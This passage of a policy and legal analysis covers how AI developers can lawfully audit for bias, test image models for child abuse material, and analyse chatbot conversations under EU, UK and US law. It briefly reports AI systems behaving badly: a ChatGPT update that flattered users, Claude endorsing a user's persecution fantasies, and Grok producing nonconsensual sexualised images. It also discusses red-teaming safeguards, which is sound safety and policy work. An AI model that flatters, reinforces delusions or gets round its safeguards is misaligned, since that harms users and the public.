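### Meta's encrypted survey and LinkedIn's estimates

Companies have tried encrypted measurement too. In *Race Data Measurement and Meta's Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021), Meta announced a voluntary survey of users' race that would use secret sharing, which it launched on Instagram in the United States in July 2022. It also announced the BISG estimates that it later used for housing advertisements.

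Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy* (2022) sets out the design:

1. A notice on Instagram sends willing users to the polling company YouGov, each with a random code.
2. YouGov asks for their race or ethnicity and stores the answer under the code. It does not know whose code it is. Meta knows, but does not see the answer.
3. YouGov splits each answer into parts and sends them to outside institutions, including three universities. It deletes the original within 30 days.
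4. Meta calculates something about each respondent, such as a score from one of its models, and sends the institutions the encrypted result under the same code.
5. The institutions jointly add up the results for one racial group, add noise and return the total.

Meta then learns one slightly inaccurate number for each question it asks. Instagram told users that neither it nor the institutions could connect responses to individuals. That is true as long as the organisations keep their records apart. Until YouGov deletes the original answers, it and Meta could combine their records and identify everyone, so the design still requires some trust in YouGov.

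Meta said it hoped to extend the method to its other platforms, but it does not appear to have published any results from the survey or announced an extension.

LinkedIn combined BISG estimates of its American members' race with a small survey in which members stated their own race. To protect both sources, it split the computation between two parties, added noise to the results, and used encryption that lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. The survey answers offset some of the weaknesses of the estimates, which cover the many members who did not answer. LinkedIn has demonstrated the system on measurements for job candidates and viewers, and has offered the design as a model for other institutions.

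Outside AI, the Boston Women's Workforce Council uses secure computation to measure pay gaps by gender and race without employers having to reveal their private data to one another. The technique can therefore work in practice, at least for simple totals.

Encryption does not correct an unrepresentative sample, so it matters whether better protection persuades more people to take part. He and colleagues surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing sensitive data to check hiring systems for bias. Respondents put the type of data and its protection near the top when they ranked the features of such a scheme, but the purpose of the audit and a gift card of up to $5 influenced them more when they had to choose between complete schemes.

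The job seekers preferred schemes that split the data between organisations over schemes that anonymised and encrypted it in one place, and they trusted research centres more than commercial companies. They were more willing to take part when a scheme asked for more data, perhaps because they thought it would do more good. They were choosing between imaginary schemes, so their answers are a weak guide to what people would do after a real rejection. Still, the results suggest that an auditor should explain the purpose of the audit at least as carefully as the encryption.

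### Why Britain still has few intermediaries

The British government has considered whether independent organisations could provide this service to many companies. In June 2023 its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer*, which drew on a public opinion study, a technical study and four workshops with legal and ethical experts. The report examined "demographic data intermediaries", which would pass data from people willing to share it to organisations that need it for bias audits.

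*Improving responsible access to demographic data to address bias* (CDEI, 2023) found that the market for demographic data intermediaries had hardly begun. It suggested that nobody wanted to go first, because demand was uncertain and the data were risky to handle. It expected asking customers directly to remain the best option for many companies in the short term. This is reasonable in Britain, where the law already lets organisations collect most of the relevant data for equality monitoring. Intermediaries are more useful where companies are not allowed to ask, or where people would not answer them truthfully.

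CDEI announced a Fairness Innovation Challenge to encourage new solutions, but two years later the wider market still had the same problems. The UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025) summarised 59 responses to a consultation on intermediaries of all kinds. Most respondents found the law unclear, particularly on whether people can let an intermediary exercise their data rights for them. They also reported that few people knew about these services and that companies made moving data slow and difficult. Some warned that a central store of personal data would attract hackers and preferred systems that fetch data from several places when needed. The government said it was investigating policy options but did not adopt any measures or discuss bias audits.

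### Whether Article 4a allows outside help

EU law may obstruct these arrangements. Condition (d) of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* prohibits special-category data from being "transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties". The condition binds only organisations that rely on Article 4a. For example, it does not apply to a university that holds data on applicants' ethnic origin for an audit with their explicit consent. Britain's exception for equality monitoring has no equivalent condition.

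It is unclear whether "other parties" in Article 4a includes processors, which are firms such as cloud hosts that handle personal data only on another organisation's instructions. The GDPR's definition of "third party" excludes processors, but the legislature wrote "other parties" in Article 4a and did not define it. A court that reads exceptions narrowly could conclude that the legislature chose the broader term to include processors.

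There are still good arguments for allowing processors. Condition (c) gives access to "authorised persons" without requiring them to be employees. Condition (b) requires state-of-the-art privacy measures, and He and colleagues read the same wording in the old Article 10(5) as including computation on split data. It would be odd for the law to encourage such methods and then forbid an outside party from running the second server. Many companies also could not use the exception if it excluded their cloud host. Processors are therefore probably allowed, though a cautious lender would keep the labels on its own machines until a court or regulator settles the point.

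An auditor who decides independently how and why to use the data is not a processor, so condition (d) appears to forbid giving that auditor the applicants' ethnic origins. The lender could instead hire the auditor as a processor, but the auditor would then have to follow the lender's instructions on using the data, which is awkward for someone whose job is to check the lender. Alternatively, the auditor could write the test, let the lender's staff run it and see only the totals. The auditor would then depend on the lender for the underlying data, as Guidehouse depended on Meta when it checked Meta's advertising figures.

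A statistics office avoids most of this because the lender sends it names and decisions, which are not special-category data in themselves, and gets back anonymous totals. No sensitive data leave the office, so condition (d) has little to apply to. The office's own legislation must allow this work.

The lender may still need an exception to Article 9, even if it never sees a label. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the CJEU held that an organisation with a Facebook page shared responsibility for Facebook's processing of visitors' data because it had helped decide what Facebook would measure, even though it received only anonymous statistics. A lender that commissions an audit by ethnic origin and chooses the groups similarly helps decide what the auditor measures.

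The CJEU's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) seems at first to help lenders that want to share coded data. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It sent some to the consultancy Deloitte under codes that only the board could link to names. The court held that such pseudonymised data are personal data for a recipient only if the recipient has means it could reasonably be expected to use to identify the people.

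Suppose the lender sends an auditor a coded list of ethnic origins and loan decisions. If the auditor cannot identify anyone, the list may not be personal data for the auditor, and one could argue that no other party has accessed special-category data. But the lender has the key, so the list remains personal data for the lender, and condition (d) also forbids transmitting it. The court similarly held that the board had to tell people in advance that Deloitte might receive their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify who wrote them. To investigate the causes of a gap, an auditor would also need postcodes, incomes and ages, which could make people identifiable without the key.

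Secret sharing more plausibly satisfies the condition, at least if applicants split their answers on their own phones. The lender then never has a complete label to transmit, and each server receives numbers that reveal nothing by themselves. A regulator could argue that the servers together process ethnic origin and that the lender arranged for them to do so. The lender would then need consent or Article 4a to justify the audit. But it would still be hard to argue that a server operator who holds only random numbers has "accessed" anyone's ethnic origin, unless the operators had agreed to combine their numbers.

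## Safety tests that involve illegal material

Bias auditors can often obtain group labels lawfully, even if an outside body has to keep them. It is much harder to test lawfully whether an image model can produce child sexual abuse material, because a test that shows the model can do so also creates an illegal image. Without such tests, however, a developer has little evidence that its safeguards work.

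Releasing an untested model is risky too. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) warns that developers, researchers and company representatives may be criminally liable for providing a model that others use to make abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces such images online, recorded 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 199 in 2024, according to the UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

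### Good-faith testers in the United States

Section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes it an offence to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child and altered pictures of identifiable children. A person who has fewer than three images has a defence if they promptly destroy them or report them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. This defence suits someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is of little use to a company that runs thousands of tests and keeps the failures for its engineers to study. The defence also covers only possession, and producing an obscene image of a child is a separate offence.

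The Constitution protects some images that involve no real child. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on pictures that merely appeared to show minors. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) discusses such limits on prosecution. These limits are a poor basis for a testing programme, because a tester cannot know in advance whether the model will invent a child or reproduce a real child's face.

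Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, is the best-known advocate of protecting testers. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reported Stanford research recommending a federal safe harbour that would let companies test their models for abuse material without fear of prosecution. Pfefferkorn repeated the call in the New York Times in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexualised images of people without their consent. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, Pfefferkorn argued that the law deters companies from rigorous testing because it does not properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users.

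The law can deter this kind of testing even if no prosecutor has ever charged a tester, because a company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a test that could lead to a prison sentence, however unlikely a prosecution is. But legal risk does not excuse every failure. xAI could have used photographs of consenting adults to test whether Grok would sexualise people, without risking a breach of the law on child abuse images.

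Congress had not created a safe harbour when Pfefferkorn wrote. The Take It Down Act of 2025 deals with publishing intimate images without consent and removing them from websites, but does not protect people who test models for child abuse material. States could exempt testers from their own criminal laws, but that would not stop a federal prosecution. A company would still need protection from Congress, or at least an assurance from the Justice Department.

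Such an assurance has a precedent. According to Newser's summary of Pfefferkorn's article, the Justice Department began protecting good-faith cybersecurity researchers in 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. The department did this through a policy on whom to charge. It could adopt a similar policy for AI testers faster than Congress could pass a law, but a later administration could withdraw it and state prosecutors could ignore it.

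### Authorised testing in Britain

British law accepts a legitimate reason as a defence to possessing an indecent image of a child, but not to making one. Someone who makes such an image must show that making it was necessary for a purpose such as preventing or investigating crime. A developer could argue that a safety test prevents crime, but would have to rely on a court agreeing afterwards. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) that companies were either legally blocked from testing or took a significant legal risk by doing it.

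In November 2025 the government announced that it would allow authorised bodies to test models for such material. Parliament has since passed the necessary powers in sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. These sections allow the Secretary of State to create a defence through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then to authorise the people who may use it. The government does not appear to have made the regulations yet. Until it does, a developer that tests for abuse material is in much the same legal position as before.

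The act does not limit who may become an authorised tester. The UK government has named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. Its *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* adds that the Secretary of State could authorise officials in the Home Office or another department. University researchers could also qualify, though nothing guarantees that they will be authorised. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations.

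The conditions for authorised testing have also not been set yet. The regulations may let the Secretary of State attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees. They may also make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Hanson promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards" without saying what they would be. According to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, the plan is for testers to assess models before release. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned group that would help protect data, prevent leaks and look after the researchers' wellbeing.

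The government leaves so much to regulations because the technology changes quickly and the conditions will be technical. This is sensible for matters such as how to store images securely. It is less convincing for basic questions, such as whether a tester who breaks a minor condition loses the defence altogether. A company needs to know that before it lets its staff begin.

The defence could cover more than images of children, because the act's list of offences also includes those on extreme pornography, intimate images of adults and written guidance on abusing children. The defence could therefore protect someone who tests whether a chatbot gives such guidance. The list does not include terrorism offences, so a developer testing whether a chatbot will write a terrorist manual must still rely on the defence of reasonable excuse in the Terrorism Act 2000.

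Section 72 of the 2026 act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted to create child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in late August 2026. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not ordinary AI developers. But a safety researcher who wants to study an offender's model would have to possess it. The offence has its own defence for preventing or investigating crime, which may protect the researcher. However, any images the model produces fall under the older offences.

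The act permits testing but does not require it, so companies will have no duty under the act to find out what their models can do. In a February 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister responded to an MP's question about making tests compulsory by pointing to the existing offences and the measures then before Parliament.

### What EU law leaves to member states

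The EU has made evidence about safeguards more important without guaranteeing that developers can lawfully obtain it. From 2 December 2026, the 2026 regulation that widened the exception for bias data also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Recital 12, a provider may not put a system on the market if the provider intends it to generate such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly be made to do so and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

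Most developers will be concerned with the second. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably" prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A provider therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, and the most direct way to get it is to try to bypass them.

Recital 13 addresses this conflict by stating that the ban should not prevent the use of an AI system where national law recognises a "without right" defence. It gives the example of red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. The phrase "without right" comes from a 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish people who produce or possess abuse images without right. This wording allows national defences, for example for scientific or medical work and for the police.

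Recital 13 keeps the AI Act's ban from blocking red-teaming that national criminal law already allows. It does not make red-teaming lawful where national law forbids it, and recital 15 confirms that member states can still prosecute. A defendant could cite recital 13 as a sign that the EU legislature regards red-teaming as legitimate, but a recital cannot create a defence to a national crime.

Each member state therefore has to decide whether safety testing counts as a legitimate purpose, whether private companies can rely on that purpose, and whether they need permission first. It must also decide whether a defence covers making an image as well as possessing one. Germany's criminal code exempts possession that serves only to carry out state tasks, tasks agreed with a state body, or professional duties. An AI developer's safety staff could argue that testing is their professional duty, but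 the exemption does not mention AI, and an exemption for possession does not cover a test that makes new images.

A company with offices in several countries could run its tests where the law is clearest. It would have to keep the images there, because an engineer who opened them in another member state or the United States might commit an offence.

### Checking training data against known images

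Developers can look for abuse images in training data without anyone on the project seeing them. The best-known example is David Thiel's December 2023 study for the Stanford Internet Observatory, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. It examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of almost six billion links to web images with captions, which developers had used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel also discussed the subject with Pfefferkorn on Stanford Law School's *The Legal & Technical Challenges of Computer-Generated CSAM*.

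Thiel relied mainly on hashes, which are digital fingerprints computed from images. Child-protection bodies that may lawfully handle abuse images keep lists of those images' hashes. A matching service can compute the hash of a picture in a dataset and compare it with the list, so the researcher learns whether the picture is a known abuse image without looking at it. This is similar to a bias audit run through a trusted third party.

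The study found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. The true number was probably higher, because hash lists contain only images that someone has already found and reported, many of the links no longer worked, and Thiel concentrated on entries that an automatic filter had marked as probably unsafe.

LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it the same month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from partners including the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The cleaned version helped developers who trained new models, but it did not change models already trained on the old version or remove the copies people had downloaded.

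The study shows that outsiders can lawfully investigate part of the problem, at least when a dataset is public. Most leading AI companies do not publish their training data, so only they can run the same check. Even a clean dataset does not prove that a model is safe, because the model can combine what it has learned from separate, lawful pictures.

### What the different tests can show

Only a direct test measures how often a complete system produces illegal images. If an authorised tester makes 3,000 independent attempts and the system produces no illegal images, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate for attempts of that kind is below about one in 1,000. That result would still be consistent with almost 100 illegal images a year if users made 100,000 such attempts annually. The tester would also learn little about untried methods of getting past the safeguards.

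Testing the released model also cannot establish what offenders could do with an altered copy. The British government's factsheet describes offenders who retrain off-the-shelf models on large numbers of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child. The EU's ban takes some account of this, since under recital 12 providers are expected to anticipate attempts to get around their safeguards "without significant technical modification".

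Authorised testing and a statutory safe harbour would allow the same direct tests, but by different people. Under the British model, the government chooses the testers in advance, so they know their tests are legal, and someone caught collecting abuse images cannot avoid liability just by claiming to be a researcher. However, ministers can leave out independent researchers and small companies, and no authorised testing can begin until the regulations are finished. A safe harbour could protect anyone who meets conditions set out in law, such as registering a test beforehand, reporting the results and deleting the images. More models would be tested, including those whose developers have no interest in testing them, but more people would also handle illegal images. Requiring registration in advance would reduce the risk of people falsely claiming to be researchers, but it would also make a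 safe harbour much more like authorisation.

Both approaches allow people to create new abuse images, which is harmful even in a secure laboratory. An image may resemble an actual victim, it may leak, and someone may have to look at it. These risks are a good reason to begin with indirect tests. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, notes in *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* that law and ethics limit what testers can generate directly. A developer can still check its training data against hashes of known abuse images, or switch off the image generator and test whether the system's request filter refuses prompts for such images.

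The usefulness of a refusal test depends on how people get access to the model. A high refusal rate is useful evidence if people can use the model only through the company's website, where every request has to pass the screening. But if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, users can remove the screening, and the refusal rate no longer matters much. The risk then depends on what the image generator itself can produce, which indirect tests can only suggest. The case for legal protection is therefore strongest for tests of downloadable models, because a company cannot recall them after someone finds a fault.

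## User conversations and raters' characteristics as evidence and training data

Privacy law restricts how developers examine users' conversations with a chatbot, and how they train models on those conversations and on people's ratings of the answers. People mention their illnesses, debts, marriages and politics in these conversations. Developers have to examine them to learn how the chatbot affects real users, because testing before release shows only how it answers invented ones.

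### Looking for users in crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
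| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each problem, checked them with clinicians and measured how often real conversations matched them. It called the results initial estimates and warned that small differences in method could change them a lot because such conversations are rare.

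The arithmetic supports the warning. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the users who show suicidal intent and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags 1.08 million of the 1.2 million people at risk, along with about 4 million others. The flagged share is 0.63%, four times the true figure. The developer can correct for this:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

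But if the false-alarm rate is really 0.6% and the developer believes it is 0.5%, the corrected estimate is 0.26% instead of 0.15%. To measure the rate that precisely, someone has to read a large sample of conversations, including many in which nothing is wrong. Even then, the readers will disagree. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether ChatGPT's answers in such conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time.

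In the EU, a label that marks someone as suicidal is health data, very probably even when the label is wrong, given the CJEU's rulings. In November 2017 Facebook announced that it would extend software for spotting suicidal posts and live videos to most of the world, but not to the EU. TechCrunch attributed the omission to European rules on profiling people by sensitive information. Three years later Instagram introduced part of the system in the EU, where it could hide or remove posts automatically. Elsewhere, Instagram also sent such posts to human reviewers who could put the person in touch with local help. It did not do this in the EU, and said it was discussing the matter with regulators.

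None of the GDPR's exceptions fits this work well. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and a suicidal person using a chatbot is usually capable. Article 4a of the AI Act covers only bias, so it would not apply to a chatbot that answers all suicidal users equally badly. A developer could ask for explicit consent when people open an account, but this would leave those who refuse unprotected. A specific law would be a firmer basis.

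California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, without including personal information. To comply, operators need some way of recognising suicidal users.

### Reporting patterns without exposing people

For many questions a developer needs to know only how common a problem is. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). It works in four steps:

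1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups with too few users, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Analysts then see a description such as "advice on ending a relationship" and the number of conversations it covers. Clio identified topics with 94% accuracy in a test on invented conversations whose topics were known. It also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's other safety filters and a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce search engine spam.

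Sharma, McCain and colleagues later used such methods in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations, for example where Claude agreed with a user's fantasies of persecution. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. These figures measure the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because chat logs seldom record what the user did next.

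OpenAI has combined automatic analysis with a trusted third party. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), software classified users' messages so that no researcher had to read them. To compare users by education and occupation, the researchers used a secure facility that held those records separately and released results only for groups of at least 100 people.

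A developer can sometimes avoid needing users' characteristics. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether ChatGPT answers people differently because of their names, which it may remember from earlier conversations. They took real requests, generated answers to each under different names, and had a language model look for patterns in the differences. When asked for five simple projects for "ECE", ChatGPT suggested projects in early childhood education when the user's name was given as Jessica, and in electrical and computer engineering when it was given as William.

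Differences that reflected a harmful stereotype appeared in about one answer in 1,000 overall, and in up to one in 100 for some tasks with older models. The model's judgments matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender, but less often for race. Like an audit with paired CVs, the method isolates the effect of a name. It can't detect worse answers to people who write in a particular dialect, because both versions of a request use the same words.

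These methods protect people from curious analysts and careless publication. The GDPR still applies to the analysis, because the software processes each conversation, including anything it contains about health or religion, before producing an anonymous total. Because the total is anonymous, it also cannot be used to help a particular user in danger.

The logs also remain a risk for as long as the developer keeps them, because a court can order their disclosure to parties that few users probably expected. In November 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to the New York Times and other publishers that were suing it over copyright.

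### User feedback and the legal basis for training

Users' ratings are an easy training signal to collect, but a developer that relies on them without examining the conversations can make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave higher ratings to conversations that carried more risk of distorting their judgment, a pattern that someone can notice only by comparing the ratings with the text.

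Under the GDPR, most developers justify such training by their legitimate interests. The EDPB set out how this works for AI in its *Opinion 28/2024*, which it adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. A developer has to pass three tests:

- **Interest.** It must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest. Building a conversational assistant can qualify.
- **Necessity.** It must need the personal data, because no less intrusive method would serve the purpose as well.
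- **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. This depends partly on what those people could reasonably expect.

A developer that wants to train on rated conversations can probably pass the first test easily. Under the second test, a regulator might ask why the developer needs the whole conversation when the rated answer and the question before it would be enough. The third test is easier to pass if the developer tells users plainly about the training, removes names, waits before using the data and lets people opt out without giving a reason. The EDPB lists measures of this kind as ways to shift the balance in the developer's favor. But if people who discuss their health opt out more often than others, the model learns less about how to answer health questions.

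The opinion also deals with models that a developer trained unlawfully. Regulators can order the developer to delete the data or even the model. Another company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. If the developer has made the model anonymous, so that the chance of extracting anyone's data from it is insignificant, the unlawful training should not affect its later use.

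In May 2025 a court in Cologne accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for Meta to train AI on adults' public posts, and refused a consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop it. Using private conversations is harder to justify, because people expect strangers to read their public posts but not their private conversations.

Legitimate interest also does not lift the ban on processing special-category data, and the EDPB expressly left that subject out of its opinion. Chatbot developers therefore have little guidance on training with sensitive conversations, such as a user's account of a miscarriage, though they have fairly good guidance on ordinary ones, such as requests for recipes.

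### The pending changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal ground for AI. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and EDPS saw no need for the article but asked for clear conditions if it stayed. In April 2026 the member states' negotiators moved to drop it. The Cypriot presidency explained the move in a note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026). It said that regulators already accepted legitimate interest for AI, that the GDPR is meant to be neutral between technologies, and that singling out one legal ground might suggest it ranks above the others. It also said that the unconditional right to object in the Commission's version could be technically difficult to honour.

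On 21 October 2026 the Council changed course and adopted a negotiating position that restores the provision as Article 88bis. Under it, developers could process personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent (Cornelißen 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). They would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Safeguards and the GDPR's ordinary right to object would apply whichever legal ground they used.

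The privacy group noyb reads the article as presuming that the company's interest always prevails. In *AI* (2026), noyb also objects that the safeguards are empty, because the duties they refer to already apply to all processing. It is right that the references add little. It is more doubtful that the article settles the balance in advance, because the legal ground it invokes includes the balancing test. If courts keep applying that test, the change may matter less than either side expects. *Digital Omnibus* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the Commission's version, because companies would still have to assess each case.

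Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). They did not all want stronger privacy. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia had objected to a rule for one technology, while Germany had wanted to exempt many organisations from the GDPR altogether.

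The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two institutions can start only after that. One of Parliament's two lead negotiators, the social democrat Marina Kaljurand, rules out compromises on data protection, while the other, Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. The current GDPR applies until the institutions agree.

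### Sensitive data that developers did not look for

The second proposed change is a new exception to the Article 9 ban, numbered 9(2)(k). ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading of the ban would make large-scale training permanently unlawful, because developers inevitably collect some sensitive data by accident.

The Council would allow such data to remain in the training data only incidentally. According to Cornelißen, a developer could not collect them on purpose and would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, the developer would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

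It is uncertain whether the exception would cover what users type into a chatbot. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that a May 2026 draft said the exception should not apply to data collected through prompts. Neither Cornelißen nor Rudl mentions that exclusion in describing the October position, and Parliament could add or remove one. With the exclusion, a developer could keep a diagnosis it had not noticed in data from a public web page, but not one from a chat. Without it, the developer would still have to argue that a diagnosis in a chat was incidental, which is plausible for a stray remark in a request for travel tips but hard to maintain for a chatbot that invites people to talk about their mental health.

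The exception would not help an auditor under any of these versions. In a presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission explained that the exception covers sensitive data that are not necessary for the purpose of the processing. A developer that wants to know whether its chatbot gives worse medical advice to Muslims needs to know which users are Muslim. The data are therefore necessary for its purpose, and it has to rely on Article 4a or consent. If it finds users' religion in its training data by accident, the new exception would require it to delete the information, not analyse it.

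A search for suicidal users fails the same test, because the developer is deliberately looking for health data. The amendments would therefore make it easier to train on conversations that happen to contain health data, but would do little to help the developer check whether the resulting model harms the people who wrote those conversations.

### Whose preferences a model learns

Developers also pay people to compare a chatbot's answers, for example by choosing between a blunt answer and a tactful one. They often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

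| | Raters | Prefer the blunt answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 56 | 70% |
| Group B | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

A common method chooses the scores so that

probability of preferring the blunt answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(blunt score − tactful score)).

The blunt answer should score 0.41 higher when all raters are pooled, but 1.39 lower for group B alone. The reward model learns the pooled figure, so training pushes the chatbot towards bluntness for everyone. Like the lender, the developer can't see this without group labels.

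Two public datasets contain the labels. One is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers. Participants gave their age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and location, among other details. The researchers obtained informed consent and let people withhold sensitive details.

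Older participants were more likely to ask about elections and travel, and younger ones about relationships and finding work. The models' ranking changed depending on which participants were included. However, because people wrote their own prompts, a difference in scores between two groups may come partly from what they asked.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google avoided that problem in *DICES Dataset* (2023). In one part of the dataset, 123 American raters all judged the safety of the same 350 conversations, so any difference between two groups' verdicts must come from the raters. The raters signed a consent form that covered the collection of detailed demographic data. Homan and colleagues later found, in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), that some differences depend on combinations of traits, such as race and gender. But dividing 123 raters by five ethnic groups,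 two genders and three age bands leaves about four people in each combination.

Consent is easier to rely on for research volunteers like these than for people who rate answers for a living and fear losing shifts. Article 4a is an uncertain substitute because it requires a risk of discrimination or a danger to safety. Ignoring one group's judgment of what counts as a threat might meet that requirement, but ignoring its preference for tactful answers probably would not. Publishing the data could also identify raters who have an unusual combination of traits.

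A developer can find signs of disagreement among raters without collecting data on their characteristics. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), trained reward models to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that raters may be judging by different standards. The developer then knows which subjects divide people, but not whether they divide by religion, age or a characteristic nobody thought to ask about.

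### Finding out which users are children

Age is not special-category data under the GDPR, but it can be the hardest characteristic to collect lawfully. A chatbot developer has to know which users are children to keep sexual role-play away from them or to warn a parent about a crisis. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) generally requires a service to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A service that checks a ten-year-old's age with a face scan or an identity document collects the child's personal information before it knows that it needs consent.

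The act also gives a service for the general public a reason not to learn its users' ages, because the service has duties under the act only if it actually knows that a user is under 13.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, tried to remove the first obstacle in a February 2026 policy statement. It said it would not take action against general-audience and mixed-audience services that collect personal information without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. To qualify, services must give users clear notice, protect the data, delete them promptly, share them only with companies that can keep them confidential, and use a method likely to be reasonably accurate. The FTC also said it would review its COPPA rule to address age checks.

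The statement is a promise about enforcement, and the FTC can withdraw it. It does not change the act, which state attorneys general can also enforce, and it does not protect a company that scans faces in Illinois without written consent. It also does not let a company use the same data for training. When the FTC revised the COPPA rule in 2025, it said that disclosing a child's data to another company to develop AI requires separate parental consent.

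Some developers estimate age from behaviour instead. In January 2026 OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active, how long they have had an account and the age they state. Adults placed in the restricted version can prove their age with a selfie. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and such a system identifies 90% of them but also misclassifies 5% of adults. It would miss ten minors and restrict 90 minors and 45 adults. Those adults, a third of everyone restricted, would have to submit an image of their face to get full access.

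To reduce those errors, a developer needs examples of how children of known ages use the service. The FTC's statement may not cover collecting these examples, because improving a predictor is a different purpose from determining one user's age. The developer could instead recruit families who consent, though children whose parents volunteer them for research may behave differently from those who use a chatbot in secret.

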